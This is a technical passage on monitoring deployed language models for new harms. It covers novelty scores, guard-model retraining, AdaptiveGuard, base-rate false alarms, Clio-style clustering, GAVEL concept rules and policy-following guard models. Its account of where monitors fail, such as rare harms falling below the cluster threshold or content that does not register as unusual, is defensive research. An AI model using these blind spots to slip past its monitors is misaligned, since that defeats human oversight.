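The threshold also comes from the training data. SESG scores each training example against all the others and sets τ at the 99th percentile, so 1% of the examples score higher. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) likewise set its threshold from familiar data alone. An operator looking for a harm that nobody has seen needs this, because there are no examples to tune the threshold on.

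Sangfor recomputes τ after every update. The gambling update, for instance, added 2,740 examples to the training data, so later conversations about gambling have close neighbors there and score low. The new examples also change the distribution of scores within the training data, so the old τ may no longer mark its top 1%. Recomputing τ keeps the cutoff current, so reviewers don't keep seeing categories the guard model has already been trained on.

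The update adds harmless conversations about gambling as well as harmful ones, so the whole subject becomes familiar. A different harm that later appeared in conversations about gambling, such as a fraud aimed at people with gambling debts, might then score too low for SESG to keep.

### From a cluster to training data

Once the reviewers confirm a new category, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. The description of gambling facilitation limits the category to texts that advance gambling. This excludes texts that only mention it, such as research on gambling and warnings against it.

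Language models then write roughly 4,000 training conversations on the same subject, half of them harmful and half harmless. For gas leaks, a harmless conversation might advise people to open the windows, leave and call the authorities. If the harmless conversations were about unrelated subjects, the guard model could get every training example right by flagging any mention of a gas leak.

The system checks the labels against the reviewers' description and runs the current guard model eight times on each text. It keeps every text that the model gets wrong even once or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easier ones. It then trains a new guard model on all the data collected so far.

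### How much the guard model improved

Ming and colleagues report F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 in percent. It includes AdaptiveGuard, an earlier self-updating guard model by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), which Ming and colleagues ran for comparison. The last column gives the score a monitor would get by flagging every case, calculated from the test set sizes.

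| Category | Original guard model | After the category's own update | AdaptiveGuard | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 21.56 | 98.98 | 18.80 | 69.4 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 60.96 | 99.21 | 70.05 | 82.1 |
| Gambling facilitation | 52.42 | 98.61 | 86.35 | 64.2 |

In all three categories, the original guard model did worse than flagging everything would have. After the updates, recall on gambling rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. F1 was still above 98 in each category after all six updates in the study.

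The test sets make the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues built them from production conversations that the guard model had misclassified, both harmful ones it had let through and harmless ones it had flagged, which lowers the starting scores. The physical-harm set is also small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases, so an F1 of 99.21 corresponds to two errors. At least one harmless case in the gambling category is easier than the description suggests. It asks how banks can detect illegal flows of money and doesn't mention gambling, so a model could classify it correctly from the subject alone.

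F1 can also hide large differences between monitors that have to keep false alarms rare. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guard models at thresholds that flag at most 5% of safe items. Its own model and one from DeepSeek had nearly the same F1 on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. At the 5% limit, its own model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek's caught 46.6%.

Each of the three updates took about 16 hours, of which people spent about two confirming the category and preparing the description and examples. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per update. The two hours cover only categories that turned out to be real. Ming and colleagues do not report how long reviewers spend on clusters they reject, or how long a harm goes on before anyone notices it.

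### Why AdaptiveGuard stayed silent

AdaptiveGuard updates itself only when its detector flags an input as unusual. The detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activation to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and takes the smaller. As in SESG, the threshold is the 99th percentile on the training data.

In the test by Ming and colleagues, this detector never flagged territorial or physical-harm misinformation, so AdaptiveGuard learned nothing about either. They explain that nothing in these texts registered as unusual. The detector did flag some of the gambling texts, and Ming and colleagues then gave AdaptiveGuard the full set of training texts written for SESG, including those the detector had not flagged. AdaptiveGuard's score of 86.35 on gambling is therefore probably higher than it would have achieved alone.

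AdaptiveGuard had done much better in its developers' own tests, with a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 harmful requests of known kinds, rewritten in strange formats, and 954 requests in plain language. They had also trained it to separate strangely formatted prompts from ordinary ones, so it learned to detect unusual form. The tests did not measure whether it would detect unusual content.

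*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) found a similar split across 14 pairs of datasets. Methods that estimate how probable a text is did better when the style or source of the text changed, and methods based on a classifier's confidence did better when the meaning changed. Neither kind worked well in all cases. An operator who reads that a detector finds "unseen" inputs should check whether the test inputs were new in style, source or meaning.

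### No measured recall for the novelty score

The study doesn't establish that SESG's novelty score found the two categories that AdaptiveGuard's detector missed. Ming and colleagues report no recall for the novelty score in the main text or the appendices. They also don't state how many clusters reached the reviewers or how many updates began with one. They write that gaps of this kind "surface mainly through deployment customers", and give the example of a bank that noticed requests about gambling getting through.

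The comparison with AdaptiveGuard is therefore uneven. AdaptiveGuard had to detect each category by itself, whereas people had confirmed the categories before SESG's training began. The high F1 scores are good evidence that a guard model can learn a new category within a day once somebody has recognized it, but not that SESG can recognize a new category itself.

Sangfor could measure recall without waiting for another new harm to appear. It could remove a known category, such as gambling, from the training data, recompute τ, and count how many real gambling conversations score above it. Repeating this for each known category would show which kinds of harm the score tends to miss. The test resembles deleting one of GAVEL's rules.

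### One million conversations

Even with perfect recall, a new harm can be too rare for SESG to send to review. Suppose a million ordinary conversations resemble the training data. About 1% of them, or 10,000, will score above τ. The table adds a new harm to this traffic and assumes that all the harm's conversations above τ fall into one cluster.

| Conversations with the new harm | Share above τ | Number kept | Share of all kept conversations | Reaches review? |
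|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 25 | 0.25% | no |
| 300 | 100% | 300 | 2.9% | yes |
| 300 | 8% | 24 | 0.24% | no |

In the first row, the novelty score works perfectly, but the cluster stops at 25 members and no reviewer sees it. It could still reach 30 later if the harm continues and SESG retains the earlier conversations. In the last row, the harm is twelve times as common, but most of it scores below τ. From the outside, an operator cannot distinguish these two situations from each other or from having no new harm.

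Lowering the minimum cluster size would catch rarer harms but also send more harmless clusters to review. Reading all 10,000 conversations without clustering them would be worse, because it would take 167 hours at one minute each, and in the first row only about one in 400 would be harmful.

The figure of 10,000 is also optimistic, because live traffic seldom matches the data used to set a threshold. AdaptiveGuard's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts in its test, although only 1% of its training data lay above the threshold. Similarly, in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), safety-monitor thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. At those rates, a monitor would flag 20,000 to 36,000 conversations in a million.

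Network security has had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a computer system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. If a detector catches every attack, about 66% of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does, and expects operators to start ignoring alarms when most are false.

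Current monitors for AI agents can also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contained an attack. If only 0.1% of runs contained an attack, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

Axelsson's example also shows why a lack of alarms can seem more informative than it is. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records, because that share involves no attack. Similarly, if 25 of a million conversations contain an unnamed harm, a monitor that never flags it is still right about that harm in nearly every conversation, because the harm is so rare.

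### Unusual does not mean harmful

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators hardly used anomaly detection for computer networks when researchers had published so much on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to known examples than at finding attacks unlike any seen before. A system that learns normal traffic and treats everything else as an attack relies on the closed-world assumption that its training data covers everything normal. Real networks are so varied that harmless oddities appear constantly, and each false alarm they cause takes up an analyst's time.

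They also described a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual traffic and telling an operator whether it is an attack. The answer can depend on local policy, since one organization may forbid what another allows.

SESG relies on its reviewers to fill this gap. Clusters help them because 30 similar conversations are easier to interpret than one strange one. But the distance between two texts doesn't show whether either violates policy. Sangfor's categories reflect the content rules where its customers operate, and a claim about territory may be prohibited in one country and merely wrong in another.

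Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to design each detector for a narrow, well-understood task. An operator looking for unnamed harms can follow this advice only in part. The operator can, for example, use separate reference data for a bank and a hospital, but can't specify the harm in advance.

How well embeddings pick out harmful text also depends on the type of harm. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), many combinations of embedding and detector reached an AUROC above 0.8 on spam, but they rarely exceeded 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language. *TAD-Bench* attributes this to the sarcasm, cultural references and other implicit cues that hate speech often relies on. The question about hot pot in Chongqing may be difficult for a similar reason. Most of it is an ordinary question about food, and an embedding could place it near many harmless ones.

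### Finding harms without a novelty threshold

An operator can also cluster all the traffic, including conversations that resemble the training data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Anthropic. A language model summarizes each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and a language model titles each group. Analysts can then look through thousands of groups for anything worrying. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

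In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. A novelty score for single conversations could easily have missed this, because each request was ordinary and only the number of them was suspicious.

Tamkin and colleagues also used the groups to look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. A group with high ratings and few flags pointed to a possible gap. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The method works only if the rating model recognizes the harm, but nobody has to write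 a rule for that harm first.

Clio has much the same difficulty with rare harms as SESG. For safety work, Anthropic removed the minimum group size it otherwise uses to protect privacy. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

Anthropic (2025) describes another approach on its Alignment Science Blog. A monitor summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. Its instructions list possible harms but also tell it to flag clearly harmful use that the list doesn't describe, and people review what it flags. Such a monitor could pick out a single conversation because it needs no cluster, but only if the underlying language model can already recognize the behavior as harmful.

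Reports from users can reveal harms that all these systems miss, as Sangfor's experience with its customers suggests. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares a list of AI harms drawn from Reddit posts with an expert list from MIT. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the expert categories, partly covered eight and missed three. But people can only report harms they notice, and someone who gives money to the false charity may never find out that it doesn't exist.

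## Adding a concept and revising the rules

Suppose a donor discovers that the charity does not exist and complains. The monitor's operator now knows about the harm and wants a rule against it. The rule needs a new concept because a real charity has the same profile under the existing ones. But naming a new concept helps only if the concept adds information that the existing ones lack.

### Defined and primitive concepts

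A defined concept is a name for a combination of existing concepts. For example, GAVEL's rules for romance scams and online-shopping scams both contain the same seven instructions to the user, joined by OR. An operator could define:

Directive ≡ Buy ⊔ Click/Enter ⊔ Download/Install ⊔ Go Somewhere ⊔ Grant/Approve ⊔ Provide/Give ⊔ Send/Transfer

The online-shopping rule would then mention three concepts instead of nine:

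Personal Information AND Payment Tools AND Directive

The romance rule would shrink from eleven concepts to five. Both rules would be easier to read, and the operator could correct a mistake in the list in one place. But no verdict would change, because replacing Directive with its definition restores the original rules. Two conversations with the same profile always have the same value for Directive.

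A primitive concept is not defined in terms of the others, so a detector or a person has to supply its value. The table compares one concept of each kind on the two charities.

| Concept | Real charity | False charity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for payment | present | present |
| Asks for personal information | present | present |
| Asks for payment or personal information (defined) | present | present |
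| Misstates who receives the money (primitive) | absent | present |

Adding this primitive concept to the original four doubles the number of profiles to 32. The rules for extortion and impersonation raise an alarm for 14 of them. A new rule, "asks for payment AND misstates who receives the money", raises an alarm for three more, including the false charity's profile.

### Conservative extensions

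Adding a concept can also change what follows about the old ones. Logicians call a larger set of axioms a conservative extension of a smaller one if it implies no statement in the smaller set's vocabulary that the smaller set didn't already imply.

Defining a new name in terms of old ones is always conservative, meaning that it does not make anything new provable in the old terms. Any model of the old axioms can be extended by letting the new name stand for whatever its definition picks out. The old axioms still hold in the extended model, so every counterexample to a statement in the old terms is still a counterexample.

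Other axioms can have side effects. Suppose an operator adds the concept Commercial with two axioms:

PaymentRequest ⊑ Commercial

Commercial ⊑ ¬PosingAsHuman

The second axiom expresses the operator's belief that commercial assistants always identify themselves as chatbots. Together, the axioms imply that no conversation with a payment request involves posing as a human. This conclusion uses only old terms and did not follow before the new axioms were added, so the extension is not conservative. The conclusion is also false, because the dating-site assistant requested payment while posing as a human. With that conversation on record, the ontology has no model.

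Even a conservative extension can change verdicts once detectors supply facts. The axiom "every donation request is a payment request" is conservative because it holds in any old model if no conversation contains a donation request. But if the donation detector fires on a conversation where the payment detector missed the request, the monitor can now infer a payment request, and the extortion rule raises an alarm if there was also a threat. A mistake by the donation detector could likewise cause a false alarm from a rule that doesn't mention donations.

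### Writing examples of the concept

One way to build a detector for a new concept is to collect texts that illustrate it. Rozenfeld and colleagues automated this for GAVEL. The operator describes a scenario to a chat program, including how the user and the assistant talk and which safety rule the assistant might break. Language models then write rules, reuse existing concepts where they can, and generate training texts for any missing concepts. Another language model checks the rules and the texts. A parallel process generates conversations for testing the new rules.

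The rules and the test conversations come from the same description. If the description omits a common form of the misuse, the rules may miss it and the test may contain no example of it.

Tests on outside data avoid part of this problem. With automatically generated concepts and rules, GAVEL caught 76% of phishing cases from one public benchmark and 97% of political-risk cases from another. On a third, it caught 91% of the racist texts and 98% of the homophobic ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false positive rates for these tests, so the results don't show how well GAVEL distinguishes these cases from harmless text.

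They do give both rates for a test of deceptive medical marketing, in which an assistant secretly promotes a medical service while pretending to offer unbiased advice. The rule is:

Healthcare AND (Being Deceptive OR Promoting) AND (Build Trust OR Role Playing)

Only Build Trust is among GAVEL's original 23 concepts. A rule using that concept alone would not distinguish deceptive marketing from a tax scam, because GAVEL detects attempts to build trust in both. With the four additional concepts, GAVEL caught 182 of 250 deceptive conversations (73%) and flagged one of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 61 of the deceptive conversations (24%) and flagged none of the harmless ones.

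The result is good evidence that a larger vocabulary can cover a subtle behavior once somebody has described it. The false positive rate is less certain, since one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The rule also depends on "Being Deceptive", a very broad concept that, like "harmful request" in PL-Guard, leaves much of the judgment to the detector, so an auditor learns less from reading the rule.

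### Defining a concept by similarity

An operator may have examples of a concept without a good description of it. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define concepts for robots by their similarity to reference images. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector z. The concept is present if the distance d from z to the nearest reference vector g is at most a threshold ε:

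min d(z, g) ≤ ε

In one example, the reference images show a robot that is not holding an object, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the concept is present at the first three steps and absent at the fourth, when the robot has grasped the object. Formulas can combine such concepts with the usual temporal operators, such as "always" and "until".

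The operator doesn't have to train a new classifier but does have to choose a threshold. Kapoor and colleagues offer a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labeled examples to obtain a guarantee:

1. Collect runs in which the concept occurs at least once, and label every step.
2. For each run, record the largest distance at any step where the concept is truly present. A threshold below this value would miss that step.
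3. Sort the n recorded distances and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

Here α is the error rate the operator accepts. With 40 runs and α = 0.10, k is 37. The threshold then has at least a 90% probability of catching every occurrence in a new run, assuming that the new run comes from the same source as the others and that the order of the runs doesn't matter.

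In a simulated driving task, the researchers compared this threshold with one chosen to maximize F1. For reaching a goal, this threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For entering a zone around an obstacle, it lowered recall from 0.94 to 0.92, because the F1-maximizing threshold was already a little looser.

An operator may have too few examples of a new harm to get the guarantee. Since k cannot exceed n, a 90% guarantee requires at least nine labeled runs, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms.

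Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret these concepts and that the method depends on how well the encoder separates them. On recordings of real robots, the monitor identified the order of events correctly in four of five tasks. In the fifth, different phases had similar vectors. A conversation monitor could have the same difficulty if conversations involving real and false charities have similar vectors. A threshold loose enough to catch other false charities would then also flag real ones.

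### Discovering concepts in learned features

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for proposing concepts that nobody has described. They distinguish tasks that begin with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks whose answer is a concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

Most of the negative results concern known concepts. Peng and colleagues review one study that used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In another study, prompting a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than changing the corresponding feature. Peng and colleagues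 suggest that features do worse at detection because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

The positive results come from searches for unknown concepts. Researchers have used autoencoders to find concepts that predict engagement with headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. Others have used them to study what a language model represents while it does addition or writes a poem. To name a feature, researchers have a language model compare texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, and propose a concept that the strong texts share. The model then labels more texts for that concept, and researchers measure how well the labels match the feature.

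An operator could use this method on conversations that share a profile but need different verdicts. They would search for a feature that the rules don't use and that separates harmful cases from harmless ones. After naming the feature, the operator could label examples and train an ordinary detector, since such detectors do better on known concepts.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) presents a similar process for images. It finds features with a sparse autoencoder, names them from a large vocabulary, and trains a concept bottleneck model on them. As with the open-vocabulary bottleneck models described earlier, the vocabulary has to contain a suitable name for each feature.

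Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders with feature directions that barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the language model actually uses a feature. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that autoencoders are expensive to train and may not find the particular concepts that a safety policy needs. Autoencoders also lose information in reconstruction, which limits discovery because reviewers cannot find a concept among the features if the autoencoder fails to represent it.

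Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving, especially when cost matters. Their case for discovery still seems persuasive when there is an outcome to predict, such as clicks on headlines. For a monitor, that outcome could be user complaints or harm labels. Without such an outcome, an operator would have to look through thousands of features, not knowing which matter.

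### Writing a policy for a guard model

Some guard models read their policy as text each time they check a conversation, so an operator can add a category without training a detector. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one from Alibaba that has 28 built-in categories and lets an operator add more or change the scope of existing ones by writing an instruction. To teach the model to follow such instructions, the developers had a larger model write extra rules for each training text. Some rules kept the text's original label and others reversed it, so the guard model could not predict the label from the text alone.

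The model's alarms were more accurate with new rules than with changes to old ones. When the developers added rules for an online marketplace, the model caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its alarms were correct. When they widened or narrowed existing categories, it caught 89% of violations, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. An operator who revises a category should therefore test harmless cases near the new boundary.

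*SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard model from Ant Group that handles both images and text. In its slower mode, the model checks the content against each active rule in turn before giving a verdict. The developers tested it on 2,000 cases, 500 for each row of the table. In each case, the active policy also contained one or more rules that did not apply. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general-purpose model.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast mode | SingGuard, slow mode |
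|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unsafe, and a new rule forbids it | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Normally safe, and no rule forbids it | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Normally unsafe, but no active rule forbids it | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Normally safe, but a new rule forbids it | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |

The last row matters most to an operator adding a category. SingGuard's slow mode did much better than the general-purpose model but still missed 43% of the content that a new rule had made unsafe. It also took 7.28 seconds per case, compared with 0.43 for the fast mode.

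In the third row, the correct answer for behavior outside the policy is "safe", even if the default policy would forbid the content. *SingGuard* states that "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe". Writing a policy at run time avoids having to build a detector, but someone still has to think of the category.

### Questioning an expert

Formal concept analysis, the mathematical study of tables of objects and their attributes, provides a systematic way to question a person. Baader, Ganter, Sattler and Sertkaya (2007) applied it to ontologies in *Completing Description Logic Knowledge Bases Using Formal Concept Analysis*. Their method starts with a fixed list of concepts and asks an expert whether everything that has certain concepts also has certain others. If the expert says yes, the program adds an axiom. Otherwise the expert has to give a counterexample, which the program adds to the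 record. The program skips questions that the axioms or the record already answer.

Suppose an operator wants to know how three concepts are related: asking for a donation, asking for payment, and misstating who receives the money. The record starts with the two charities, which both ask for a donation and therefore for payment. Only the false charity misstates who receives the money.

| Question | Answer | Addition |
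|---|---|---|
| Does every conversation ask for a donation and payment? | no | a question about the weather, with none of the three concepts |
| Does every request for a donation ask for payment? | yes | the axiom Donation ⊑ PaymentRequest |
| Does every request for payment ask for a donation? | no | an honest shop, which asks only for payment |
| Does every conversation that misstates the recipient ask for a donation and payment? | no | an assistant that lies to a past donor about where the money went and asks for nothing |
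| Does every conversation that misstates the recipient and asks for payment ask for a donation? | no | a fake shop, which does both but asks for no donation |

The program stops after these five questions. The last two answers help with writing rules. A rule that required a donation request would miss the fake shop, and a rule that required any payment request would miss the lie to the past donor.

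The finished ontology is complete in that, for any two groups of concepts from the list, either the axioms imply that everything with all the concepts in the first group also has all those in the second, or the record contains a counterexample. This guarantee holds if the expert answered correctly. It does not cover conclusions that contain "or", such as "every request for payment is for a sale or a donation".

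It also doesn't cover concepts outside the list. In this run, the program would never ask about an assistant that persuades people to stop taking medicine. But the questions can expose a missing concept indirectly. If the list contained only "asks for payment", "asks for personal information" and "harmful", the program might ask whether every conversation with the first two is harmful. The expert would answer no and give the real charity as a counterexample. With the false charity also on record, the two descriptions would differ only in "harmful", and the expert could look for what else distinguishes the charities.

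The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so the method seems more practical for a few related concepts than for all 23 of GAVEL's.

### Old records and the new concept

Records from before the concept was added contain no value for it. If the database fills the gap with "absent", a report will show that no conversation last year misstated who received the money, although nobody checked. The correct value is "unknown". An operator can tell which concepts were checked by storing the vocabulary version with every profile.

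The difference affects verdicts when the operator applies new rules to old records. Suppose the operator has a million stored conversations, 30,000 of which contain a request for payment. The operator adds two concepts, "misstates the recipient" and "verified recipient", and uses each in a rule. The table shows the results for those 30,000 conversations.

| New rule | New concept read as absent | New concept read as unknown |
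|---|---|---|
| Payment AND misstates the recipient | no alarm | unknown |
| Payment AND NOT verified recipient | 30,000 alarms | unknown |

For the other 970,000 records, both rules are false whatever the value of the new concept, assuming the payment detector was right. The operator therefore has to re-examine only 3% of the total.

To fill in the missing values, the operator has to run the new detector on the old conversations. Few operators will have stored the activations. GAVEL uses 57,344 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would take about 115 megabytes. An operator who has kept the text can recreate the activations by running it through the same version of the model. If either the text or that version is gone, the value may have to remain unknown. For a concept that depends on outside information, such as a register of charities, the operator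 also needs the register as it was at the time of the conversation.

Changes to the vocabulary can also distort trends. Once false charities have their own category, the number of cases in "Other" falls and the number of recorded false charities rises from zero, even if the number of frauds stays the same.

### Changing rules that contain NOT

A new rule can only add alarms if the operator leaves the old rules and detectors unchanged. Adding an exception to an old rule can only remove them. Suppose the extortion rule often flags lawful debt notices, and the operator changes it to:

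Making a threat AND asking for payment AND NOT lawful debt notice

The exception should prevent some false alarms. But if the new detector misclassifies the moneylender's threat as a lawful notice, the monitor no longer raises the correct alarm, even though the threat detector works as well as before. The operator should therefore test the exception on both lawful notices and harmful conversations that resemble them.

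Changing a definition can affect several rules. If an operator adds "asks the user to call a number" to Directive, the online-shopping and romance rules will both cover more conversations, and a rule that contains NOT Directive will cover fewer. Before making the change, the operator can list every rule that uses the concept, directly or through another definition.

### What to test again

How much the operator has to test again depends on the change.

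| Change | What it can affect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new defined concept that only shortens rules | nothing | that the old and new rules are logically equivalent |
| A new rule using existing concepts | additional alarms | the rule on stored profiles |
| A new concept with a separate detector | rules that use it, directly or through axioms | the detector and those rules on old conversations |
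| A new concept in a shared detector | every concept score | all rules on all labeled cases |

GAVEL is an example of the last row because one network detects all its concepts. Adding a 24th concept requires a new output and new training. Under GAVEL's labeling scheme, all 6,900 existing training texts would count as lacking the new concept. If the operator added Healthcare, a Build Trust text in which the assistant poses as a doctor would train the detector to mark healthcare as absent. Someone should therefore check the old texts for the new concept before training.

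Retraining can also shift the scores of the old concepts, so their thresholds may no longer be suitable. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not report how the nine original rules performed after the concepts for deceptive marketing were added.

A guard model that reads its policy as text needs no retraining when a rule is added or revised, but the operator should still test the whole policy. In SingGuard's tests, the slow mode wrongly flagged 8.4% of the safe content that no active rule prohibited.

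The labels of old cases may need to change as well. In the earlier sample of 100 conversations, the two original rules made ten errors. Once someone relabels the five conversations with harmful medical advice, the same rules make 15. Suppose the operator adds a concept and a rule for such advice, and the new rule catches four of the five and causes one false alarm. The monitor now makes 12 errors, down from 15 on the corrected labels. It would look worse if compared with the original ten, because those were counted on the old labels.
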